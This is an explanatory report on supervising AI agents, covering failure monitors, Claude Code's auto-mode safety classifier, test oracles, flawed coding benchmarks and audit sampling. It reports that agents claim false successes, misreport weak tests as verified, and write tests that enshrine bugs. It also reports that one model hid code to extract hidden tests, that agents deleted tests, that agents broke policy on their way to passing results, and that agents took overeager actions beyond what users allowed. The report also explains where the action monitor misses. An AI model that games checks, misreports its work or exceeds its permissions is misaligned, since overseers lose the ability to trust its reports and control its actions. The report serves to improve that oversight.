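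CURA's combined score for finished runs had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for the total token count alone. With only 71 failures, a gap that small could be chance (p = 0.10). During a run, CURA did better at the 10% and 20% budgets. At 10% it caught 41% of failures, while a running token total and a rule that flags any run reaching step 40 each caught 34%. At 20% it caught 56%, compared with 38% for the token total, but at 5% the token total was slightly ahead. A desk with no monitor could reasonably start with a step limit, which takes minutes to build.

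When Kumar and colleagues tested adding signals one family at a time to a baseline of run length and token count, phrases from the reasoning text raised the AUROC by only 0.003. The signal based on the screen raised it by 0.025, the only statistically significant gain. Without the agent's own text, this monitor would have performed almost as well, at least when scoring finished runs.

### Twenty-three recoveries and fifteen extra tasks

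Kumar and colleagues also report that the alarm led to the recovery of 23 failures, and that the system with the alarm solved 305 tasks, up from 290. The two figures measure different things, so the gain of 15 tasks need not match the 23 recoveries.

The researchers reran 70 tasks that the agent had previously failed, this time with the alarm switched on. When the alarm sounded, Claude Opus 5 looked at the run and could send a correction or make the agent plan again. The alarm sounded in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded.

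The 305 also accounts for the harm done to good work. At the same setting, the alarm had sounded in 46 of the 290 runs that originally succeeded. Kumar and colleagues reran those 46 with the same help available, and only 38 succeeded again. That gives 290 − 8 + 23 = 305. (The figure of 313 appears in the paper too, for a system that somehow knows in advance which runs will fail.)

Both experiments used the looser 20% budget, at which the alarm sounded in 15.9% of successful runs, so the 6.6% false-alarm rate does not apply to the 23 recoveries. Some tasks would also succeed on a second attempt without any help. Kumar and colleagues judged 13 of the changes consistent with ordinary variation between reruns, and they did not try the same interventions at random moments. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 15-task gain is due to the alarm.

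### Simple classifiers and language-model judges

Advani tried a simpler monitor that scores a run after it has finished. It counts the words and pairs of words in the record, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them are associated with false success. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, its AUROC was about 0.83.

The usual alternative is a language-model judge, which reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges with five different prompts each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best score, 0.64, when the agent's closing message was removed from the record. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help, and Sonnet then scored 0.63.

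Confident wording misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored runs that ended in a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of the real outcome. In many cases the judges were separate models from separate companies, but they failed the first test because their evidence came mostly from the agent's own account.

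The classifier also reads the agent's words, but it has the advantage of having learned from real outcomes how false successes tend to sound. On an easier split of the data, its AUROC was 0.924 without the closing message and 0.934 with it, so its signal did not come only from the final claim. It can still be manipulated. When Advani had a model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, the classifier's verdict flipped in 10 of 50 cases, and two judges each flipped in 11 of 45.

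Some of the 0.83 may also come from recognising the type of task. Telecom accounts for 44% of the successful runs but only 2% of the false successes, so a rule that simply labelled telecom conversations safe would score about 0.71 across the whole corpus. Task recognition can't be the full explanation, because the classifier scored 0.834 on the smaller set that Advani used for the judges, which was balanced across domains as far as possible. But it fits the drop to between 0.66 and 0.70 when classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse.

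With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83, while a more complex one got worse. But if 6% of refunds are false successes, the shop would have to check about 1,700 cases to collect 100 of them. New models were less of a problem than new domains. The classifier still averaged about 0.91 on runs by a model family missing from its training data.

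Advani's AppWorld results deserve less weight, even though the gap is wider. A classifier that reads the sequence of software calls had an AUROC of 0.95, and the best judge had 0.54. All the runs in that comparison had failed, and the task was to separate false successes from admitted failures. A supervisor doesn't need a monitor for this because the agent's status entry already separates them. The comparison is also unfair to the judges because they were asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5.

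### Judges that can check for themselves

All of Advani's judges came out in 2024 or 2025, and none could query the system the agent had worked on. Newer tests give judges that access. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, describes judges that run explicit checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting the state of the environment. Its definition also includes judges that only reassess another check's findings, so a company buying an "agentic judge" should ask whether it ever checks the system's own records.

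Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *AJ-Bench*. They tested judges on 516 runs across web research, files and databases, and office software. For all but the web research runs, they rebuilt the final state so that a judge with tools could inspect it. They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number up to 100.

| Judge | All tasks, reading only | All tasks, with tools | Database tasks, reading only | Database tasks, with tools |
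|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested | 73.2 | not tested |

Tools raised each of the two models' overall scores by about 13 points. Allowing more rounds of checking raised the scores further, but more reasoning did not reliably do so. These results support giving a judge access to the outside state.

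On the other hand, Gemini 3 Pro did better by reading alone than GPT-5-mini did with tools, so a stronger model can make up for a lack of access. The gains were smallest on database tasks, which are the most similar to refunds. None of the scores is high, given that a judge that passes every run has an F1 of 66.7 for detecting success when half the runs are successes. F1 cannot be compared directly with Advani's AUROC figures, so the results do not show whether these judges would beat the simple classifier.

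A fixed program may check an application's state more reliably than a language-model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the application's exact state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language-model judge that searched the record for evidence agreed on 95. The judge saw only part of what had happened and had to infer the rest, and some failed runs looked approximately right on the screen.

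### Claude Code auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the best-documented monitor in everyday use. Users originally had to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

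Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user allowed. With only tool calls as input, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Delegation complicates the first test here too, because one agent's instruction to another takes the place of the user's message and makes the second agent's actions appear fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when an agent delegates work and again when the results come back.

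The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length about whatever the first flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

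The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. The 0.4% applies to single tool calls, so if errors were independent, a run of 100 calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one needless block.

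In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. An overeager agent misreads its instructions in much the same way. So the classifier, itself a Claude model, does quite well on the first test but less well on the second.

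For the third test, the default rules block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. But the agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without the classifier's review.

Later figures are somewhat better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study, or 89%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked it with synthetic cases. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by adding facts about the outside system to the tool-call log, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The ranking of signals would predict that such facts help. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks, but the classifier also improved on a set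 that Apollo had kept back. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the attacks were deliberately harsher than normal use.

In auto mode, a blocked agent normally gets the reason and looks for another way, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This exception signal doesn't depend on the agent reporting difficulty. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, but agents built with Anthropic's software development kit start in manual mode, so a company that runs a fleet of agents may have to switch auto mode on.

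The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous, but a task can fail without any dangerous action. If a refund agent looks up the order, never calls the payment system, and tells the customer the money is on its way, auto mode has nothing to block.

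## Checking results with test oracles and external verifiers

A monitor that blocks dangerous actions won't catch a refund agent that never calls the payment system, but the payment provider's ledger will show that the payment is missing. A supervisor could have a script check the ledger for a payment of the right amount to the right customer before each case closes. Somebody still has to work out what the customer was owed, and if that takes as long as handling the refund, the agent saves no time.

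The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed more than three decades of work on it. Researchers had become good at generating inputs automatically, but had paid much less attention to checking the outputs automatically.

Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle *D* with an imaginary one, the ground truth *G*, which always gives the right answer. For any behaviour *a*:

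D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a)

D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a)

An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, which means its false-accept rate is zero. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, which means its false-reject rate is zero. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a script that rejects every refund is sound and one that accepts every refund is complete, but in general no oracle can have both. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner therefore treats oracles as heuristics, which help people decide but sometimes lead them to the wrong decision.

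### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the knowledge of the correct answer comes from. The agent tasks in this table are illustrations.

| Kind | Source of the answer | Agent task it suits | Failures it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification or written rule | Paying refunds under a precise returns policy | Mistakes in the policy, and anything it leaves out |
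| Derived | An earlier version, a second program, or a known relation between results | Rewriting a price calculator without changing its prices | Mistakes that the old and new versions share |
| Implicit | Faults that are wrong in any program, such as a crash | Importing supplier files overnight | A plausible but wrong result |
| Human | A reviewer's knowledge, including norms nobody wrote down | Drafting a reply to an angry customer | Whatever the reviewer doesn't know or has no time to notice |

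A specified oracle is only as reliable as the record it checks. A script that checked a website's confirmation page instead of its stored data would have accepted the forged confirmations that fooled the browser agents.

Derived oracles help when nobody has written a full specification. Regression tests, for example, treat the previous version of a program as correct. That works until the requirements change. If the shop introduced a new returns policy last week, the previous version's results are no longer a valid standard.

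A metamorphic relation is a derived oracle that states how several results must fit together, so it needs no correct answer for any single input. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program *p* that computes the exponential function eˣ. A tester may not know e^0.3, but does know that eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, so p(0.3) × p(−0.3) must equal 1. If the program returns 1.350 and 0.741, the product is 1.000 and the program passes. If it returns 1.350 and 0.761, the product is 1.027, and at least one of the answers must be wrong.

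But a program that computed 2ˣ by mistake would return 1.231 and 0.812, whose product is also 1.000 after rounding. The relation holds for any base, so it can't detect a wrong base.

A refund desk could use the same idea on a test copy of its system. Returning a $30 item and a $20 item together should produce the same total as returning them separately. This check would catch an agent that loses an item from a combined return, but it would miss one that wrongly deducts a 10% fee, because that agent would pay $45 both ways. If the shop's policy is to charge a fixed fee per return, the two totals should differ, and the check would reject correct work.

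### Measuring a part before calling it finished

Mechanical design suits oracles well because software can measure a part exactly. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) gave agents 13 written specifications for parts such as flanges, brackets and stepped shafts. The agents wrote code that built each part in a computer-aided design program. A grader then measured the parts and applied 122 checks across the 13 tasks. The checks covered properties such as dimensions, hole positions and volume, and each had a published tolerance.

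Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) tried every task three times in each workflow, for a total of 156 attempts per workflow. In the simplest workflow, an agent wrote its code once and reported whether it was done. In another, the agent received measurements of the part after each revision and could not claim completion until it had seen measurements of its final version. A third split the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, all using the same model.

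Rodrigues and colleagues count a result as a silent failure when the code produces a valid solid and the agent claims completion, but the part fails at least one check, so all their silent failures are false successes.

| Way of working | Correct parts | Claim precision | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 64.1% | 64.1% | 22 of 156 (14.1%) |
| Measurements, with a claim allowed before the final ones | 64.1% | 67.6% | 14 of 156 (9.0%) |
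| Measurements, with a claim allowed only after the final ones | 77.6% | 96.0% | 5 of 156 (3.2%) |
| Planner, coder and checker | 61.5% | 95.5% | 4 of 156 (2.6%) |

In the single attempts, agents claimed completion 153 times and were wrong 55 times. An implicit oracle could catch 33 of those 55 false claims, because the code had not produced a valid solid and anyone who tried to open the part would notice. The other 22 parts looked finished, and finding their faults required measuring them against the specification.

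The second row of the table shows the ablation, an experiment that changes one element to see what it contributes. These agents received the same measurements as those in the third row, but they could revise their code and claim completion in the same message, before seeing measurements of the final part. Forbidding this cut silent failures from 14 to 5 and raised claim precision from 67.6% to 96.0%. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the rule about claims, not to the feedback.

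The evidence for this is stronger for claim precision than for silent failures. The drop in silent failures from 14 to 5 could be chance (p = 0.056), and Qwen's count rose from zero to two. Two of the four models also did their runs under the looser rule three months after the others, one of them through a different provider. The difference in claim precision is much too large to be chance, although this timing gap could have contributed to it.

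The claim rule doesn't ensure that the part is correct. The measurements came without target values or a verdict, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification, and sometimes it did so and ignored the result. One DeepSeek agent built a flanged bushing whose central hole was 15 millimetres long instead of 30. The agent noted in its final reply that the hole was half the required length, then claimed completion with a confidence of 0.60. A desk that already has a script to compare results with the specification should use it to decide whether the work is complete. The rule is most useful where software can measure a result but nobody has automated the comparison. On the refund desk, an agent would be unable to close a case until it had received the ledger entry as it stood after the agent's last action.

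The version with a separate checker was about as precise but claimed completion in 57% of attempts, versus 81% under the claim rule. The checker held back 11 correct parts. It judged from measurements, so its precision is not evidence that a second agent reading only the first agent's report would do as well.

The experiment is small. The 95% interval for the 14.1% rate is 5.8 to 24.4%, two tasks produced 19 of the 31 silent failures in the three main conditions, and the experiment included no OpenAI or Google models. The improvement from single attempts to the claim rule is more reliable than the rates. It appeared in all three repetitions and remained when Rodrigues and colleagues made every tolerance four times tighter or looser.

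### When the oracle is wrong

Partway through the study, Rodrigues and colleagues found that their own grader was too lenient. It had passed a plate whose four holes went only 5 millimetres into 8 millimetres of material, because it checked the holes' width but not their depth. They added checks of depth, hole position and centre of mass, then regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none from fail to pass. Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures. The regraded attempts included 48 silent failures in total, so the original grader had missed about a third of them.

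The one-way movement is expected, since adding requirements can hardly make a failed part pass. It means that an oracle built from a list of properties tends to undercount failures, because no such list is complete.

A mechanical engineer, one of the paper's three authors, found errors in the other direction when he graded 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. He disagreed with the grader on 14. Ten of these were L-brackets, whose specification can reasonably be read in two ways, with the base 40 millimetres deep if the wall stands inside it or 48 if the wall stands outside. Among the other parts, he overturned 4 of 62 verdicts, all from fail to pass. When the L-bracket is excluded, silent failures fell from 11.1% with single attempts to 1.4% under the claim rule.

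The bracket would cause problems for any verifier, because a result that is correct under one reading of an ambiguous specification looks wrong under another. A returns policy that allows refunds "within 30 days" has the same defect if it doesn't define when the 30 days start.

### Wrong patches that pass their tests

Coding benchmarks offer the most evidence on how often automatic checks err, because many people have re-examined their tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the description of a bug and writes a patch (a change to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix and that the agent has not seen.

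In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined three agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Not every difference is an error, so they read a sample of 77 and judged 28.6% of those certainly wrong. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by roughly six percentage points.

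In one case, a geometry program wrongly rejected ordinary coordinates as imaginary under a particular setting. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates under that setting. The error went away and the tests passed, but the program now accepted points it should have rejected.

Newer agents don't come out better. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems and rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20%. (An early recount, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), cut one GPT-4 agent's score on the full benchmark from 12.47 to 5.49%, partly by excluding problems whose description contained the solution.)

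These percentages are shares of the patches that passed. The false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass, can be far higher. Yu and colleagues report that 16.6% of the leading agent's patches were wrong but passed the original tests, while 21.2% failed them. If all the failing patches were wrong, the original tests accepted 16.6 / (16.6 + 21.2), or 44%, of this agent's wrong patches. The calculation also assumes that the strengthened tests are correct, which they may not be. By this estimate, the original tests stopped only a little over half of the agent's wrong patches, fewer than a supervisor might expect after reading that a fifth of passing work is wrong.

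Human reviewers apply a still stricter standard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by agents without telling them who wrote them. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency between reviewers. Not all of the rejected patches were incorrect, as some maintainers objected to style or to departures from the project's conventions, which a test of the program's behaviour can't detect. The agents also got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could revise the patch after feedback.

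### Correct work that fails

Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description doesn't mention, so a patch that did the same job under another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention.

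OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests require unnecessary details, while others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch passes. Engineers considered weak coverage the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, but a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision,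 put the figure at 4.1%. AI reviewers may therefore be worse than engineers at noticing what a test leaves out.

An audit by the data company Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The rates for Datacurve's own benchmark were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in that result, and it used a language model to decide which patches were correct.

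### What each error costs

Suppose a verifier with Datacurve's SWE-bench Pro error rates checked the earlier hundred refunds, of which 80 were correct and 20 wrong. It would accept one or two of the wrong refunds and reject about 19 of the correct ones, so about half of the 37 or so refunds it rejected would be correct.

A false reject takes up the supervisor's reading time. It can also spoil good work, if the system sends a correct refund back to an agent that then pays it again. But the supervisor sees these errors and can fix a check that keeps rejecting sound cases. A false accept takes none of the supervisor's time until a customer complains or the accounts don't balance, and by then it may be too late to recover the money. Nobody has a reason to open a case that the verifier has marked correct, so the supervisor has to audit a sample of accepted cases to learn how often false accepts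 happen.

Retries change the balance. Many systems return rejected work to the agent until it passes. If each wrong attempt has an independent chance β of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* wrong attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

With β = 8.5%, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 36%, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not. An agent may repeat one mistake and fail every time, or it may learn from each rejection what the check tests and pass sooner than the formula implies. A desk should therefore limit retries and treat a case that passed on the fifth attempt with more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

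### Tests that the agent wrote

An agent that applies last month's 10% fee to a $50 refund might pay $45 and then write a test confirming that the payment equals $45. The test will pass, so the mistake will go unnoticed until someone compares the test with the current policy.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of tests written by coding agents, cites controlled experiments in which language models frequently wrote tests that recorded what a program did rather than what it should do. If the program had a bug, the buggy behavior became the expected result. Developers call this "test theater".

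Agent-written tests can also cover too little. *SCATE* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had to write tests for part of an open-source library. The agent reported the tests as "generated and verified", although they exercised only 31% of the code's branches (the alternative paths it can take).

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that tests written by agents can reveal unusual cases and help locate a fault, but that a wrong expectation in a test can misdirect the repair. These tests are aids for the agent's own work, and a supervisor shouldn't count them as verification.

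It helps to have a second agent write the tests from the specification without seeing the first agent's solution, unless both agents misread the specification in the same way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which argues for independent assurance of software built by agents, cites evidence that language models favour their own output when they evaluate it. Another precaution is to hide some tests from the agent writing the code. The same paper describes SpecBench, a benchmark where agents scored better on visible tests than on hidden ones. The gap grew with the size of the program.

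### Passing without doing the task

An agent can find a way to pass a test without doing the intended task, even if somebody else wrote the test. METR (2026) met this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

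METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
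|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The last row shows what a supervisor would see by checking only which tests passed. The agent looks more than twenty times as capable there as under METR's standard method. METR had help that most supervisors lack, including access to the model's raw reasoning. It believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so supervisors may have some control over the rate.

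Models can pass tests by copying or remembering solutions, without tampering with the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

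One way to look for shortcuts is to set tasks that agents can't pass honestly. *Who Verifies the Builder?* also describes ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tests that contradict the specification, so any agent that passes must have taken a shortcut. Agents passed by deleting tests, among other methods. A refund desk could similarly invent a few cases in which the policy forbids a refund but the closing check requires one. An agent that closes such a case as resolved has violated the policy to satisfy the check.

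### Correct results from improper procedures

An agent can also refund the right customer the right amount after skipping the identity check or misstating the policy to the customer, and the ledger will show no error. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They measured it on tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Advani used.

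They gave three models the airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each. A run counted as a proper success only if the benchmark passed it and it also met six conditions:

- the agent's actions followed the policy
- its statements about the policy were accurate
- it had done what it claimed to have done
- the data it reported matched what it had retrieved
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
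- it answered the customer's questions

Each of the seven results is 0 or 1, and their product is 1 only for a proper success. A polite and complete answer therefore scores 0 if it breaks a rule.

| Model and domain | Passed the benchmark | Also met all six conditions | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
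| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks when only results were judged, but Kimi came out well ahead when the procedure was judged too. On airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy did not allow, Kimi's violations were mostly misstatements of the policy, and Mistral most often misreported data, such as by inventing flight details or miscalculating refunds.

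GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases in which it had found a corrupt success and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. Their check supports the violations GPT-5 reported but doesn't measure how many it missed. Every violation of the six conditions also counts equally, whether it is a slightly wrong statement about a fee or an unauthorised payment, so the 27 to 78% overstates the share of successes that a shop would want to reverse.

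Corrupt successes add to the problem of false success. Advani points out that the two categories don't overlap, because a false success fails the benchmark's check of the final state and a corrupt success passes it. Checking only the final state would therefore miss corrupt successes.

Some procedural checks need only a script, which can confirm from the tool-call log that the agent verified the customer's identity before it paid, or that every action mentioned in the closing message has a matching call. Judging whether a sentence about the returns policy is accurate usually takes a language model or a person. Both kinds of check need a written policy, and neither covers the unwritten customs that an experienced clerk would follow.

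### Work with no cheap oracle

Nobody knows the answer in advance for much of the work people would like to delegate. Suppose the shop asks an agent which of three countries it should expand into. Barr and colleagues quote a description of "non-testable" programs as those written "to determine the answer in the first place", which also fits the agent's research brief well. Waiting to see how the expansion turns out would take years, and the result would depend on much besides the advice.

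Partial oracles can still check properties that any good brief must have. A program can test whether the cited documents exist, quotations appear in them and table columns add up. Metamorphic relations apply here too. Testers have used them on search engines, where nobody knows the complete list of correct results. The brief's recommendation should stay the same if someone lists the three countries in a different order, and a higher estimate of shipping costs should not make a country look more attractive.

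Another option is a pseudo-oracle, an independently produced second answer to the same question. If two agents recommend different countries, at least one brief needs attention. If they agree, the supervisor has learned less, because two agents built on the same model may have relied on the same poor source.

Suppose 20 of 100 briefs contain a serious error, and partial checks catch half of these without rejecting any sound brief. Ten of the 90 briefs that pass are still wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11%. That is a worthwhile improvement for very little reading. But the remaining errors are mostly those the checks could not detect, such as a misjudged market or an important source that the agent didn't find. On work like this, the checks are a good way to raise exceptions but a poor way to decide which briefs can go unread.

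The remaining oracle is a knowledgeable person. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts in each field write the tasks, and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Human judgments aren't ground truth either. When METR asked maintainers to review human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

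## Audit sampling of work that raised no alarm

Some wrong refunds will get past both the monitor and the checks, however carefully a shop builds them, and nobody will open those cases. In the earlier example of 100 refunds, the supervisor opened 26 and found 14 wrong ones. The same 26 would have reached the supervisor whether all of the other 74 were correct or 30 of them were wrong, so the supervisor could not tell whether those 14 were all of the failures or only 14 of 44.

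A supervisor can find out by reviewing a random sample of the 74. Each wrong refund is as likely to be drawn as each correct one, so the share of wrong refunds in the sample is a fair estimate of their share among all unflagged cases. Customer complaints are no substitute, because a customer who received too much money has little reason to write in. Picking cases that look odd doesn't work either, since the monitor probably flags most of those already. The script that draws the sample should run after the agents have closed their cases, and the agents shouldn't be able to read or change it.

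The choice of list to sample from also matters. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, explains that sampling a record can't reveal items missing from it. Auditors looking for sales that a company left out of its books can sample shipping documents. A refund desk should likewise sample customers' messages or the warehouse's list of returned parcels, because a list of closed cases omits any customer whose message no agent picked up.

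### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the supervisor audits *n* unflagged cases and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all unflagged cases were wrong, one random audit would come out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent audits would all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

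(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for each quantity in turn gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, *n* is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so 299 clean audits support a rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers harm. In one example, seven patients take a drug and none loses any hearing, but the researchers can conclude at 90% confidence only that the true rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

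When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without complications.

| Clean audits | Exact 95% limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
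| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

According to the PCAOB, the size of a population has virtually no effect on the sample size needed unless the population is very small. The same 299 audits, about 15 hours of reading at three minutes each, would be enough for ten thousand refunds or a million. The share of work that needs auditing therefore falls as a fleet grows.

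The 1% is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. If every rate had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate after 299 clean audits would be about 0.33%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the cautious limit in later calculations can backfire. For example, a shop that budgets for losses at 1% may spend money it needed elsewhere on extra checks. They recommend combining the sample with what people already know. That is sensible for agents with a long record, but it is open to abuse, because a manager who starts out convinced that the agents are reliable will need hardly any audits to stay convinced.

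### When the audit finds failures

If 3 of 300 audits find a wrong refund, the best estimate of the rate is 1%. The textbook interval around it, known as the Wald interval, is

1% ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 300)

which runs from −0.1% to 2.1%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low as well. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the usual advice on when this interval is safe can't be trusted. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. With *x* failures in *n* audits, p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

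[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 failures in 300, it runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. Most statistical software will calculate it.

A supervisor can also plan for a failure or two. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 473 audits if one fails and 628 if two fail. The supervisor has to choose the sample size and the number of failures allowed before starting. Someone who plans for 299 clean audits, finds a failure, and keeps auditing until the results look good enough has given the agents several chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

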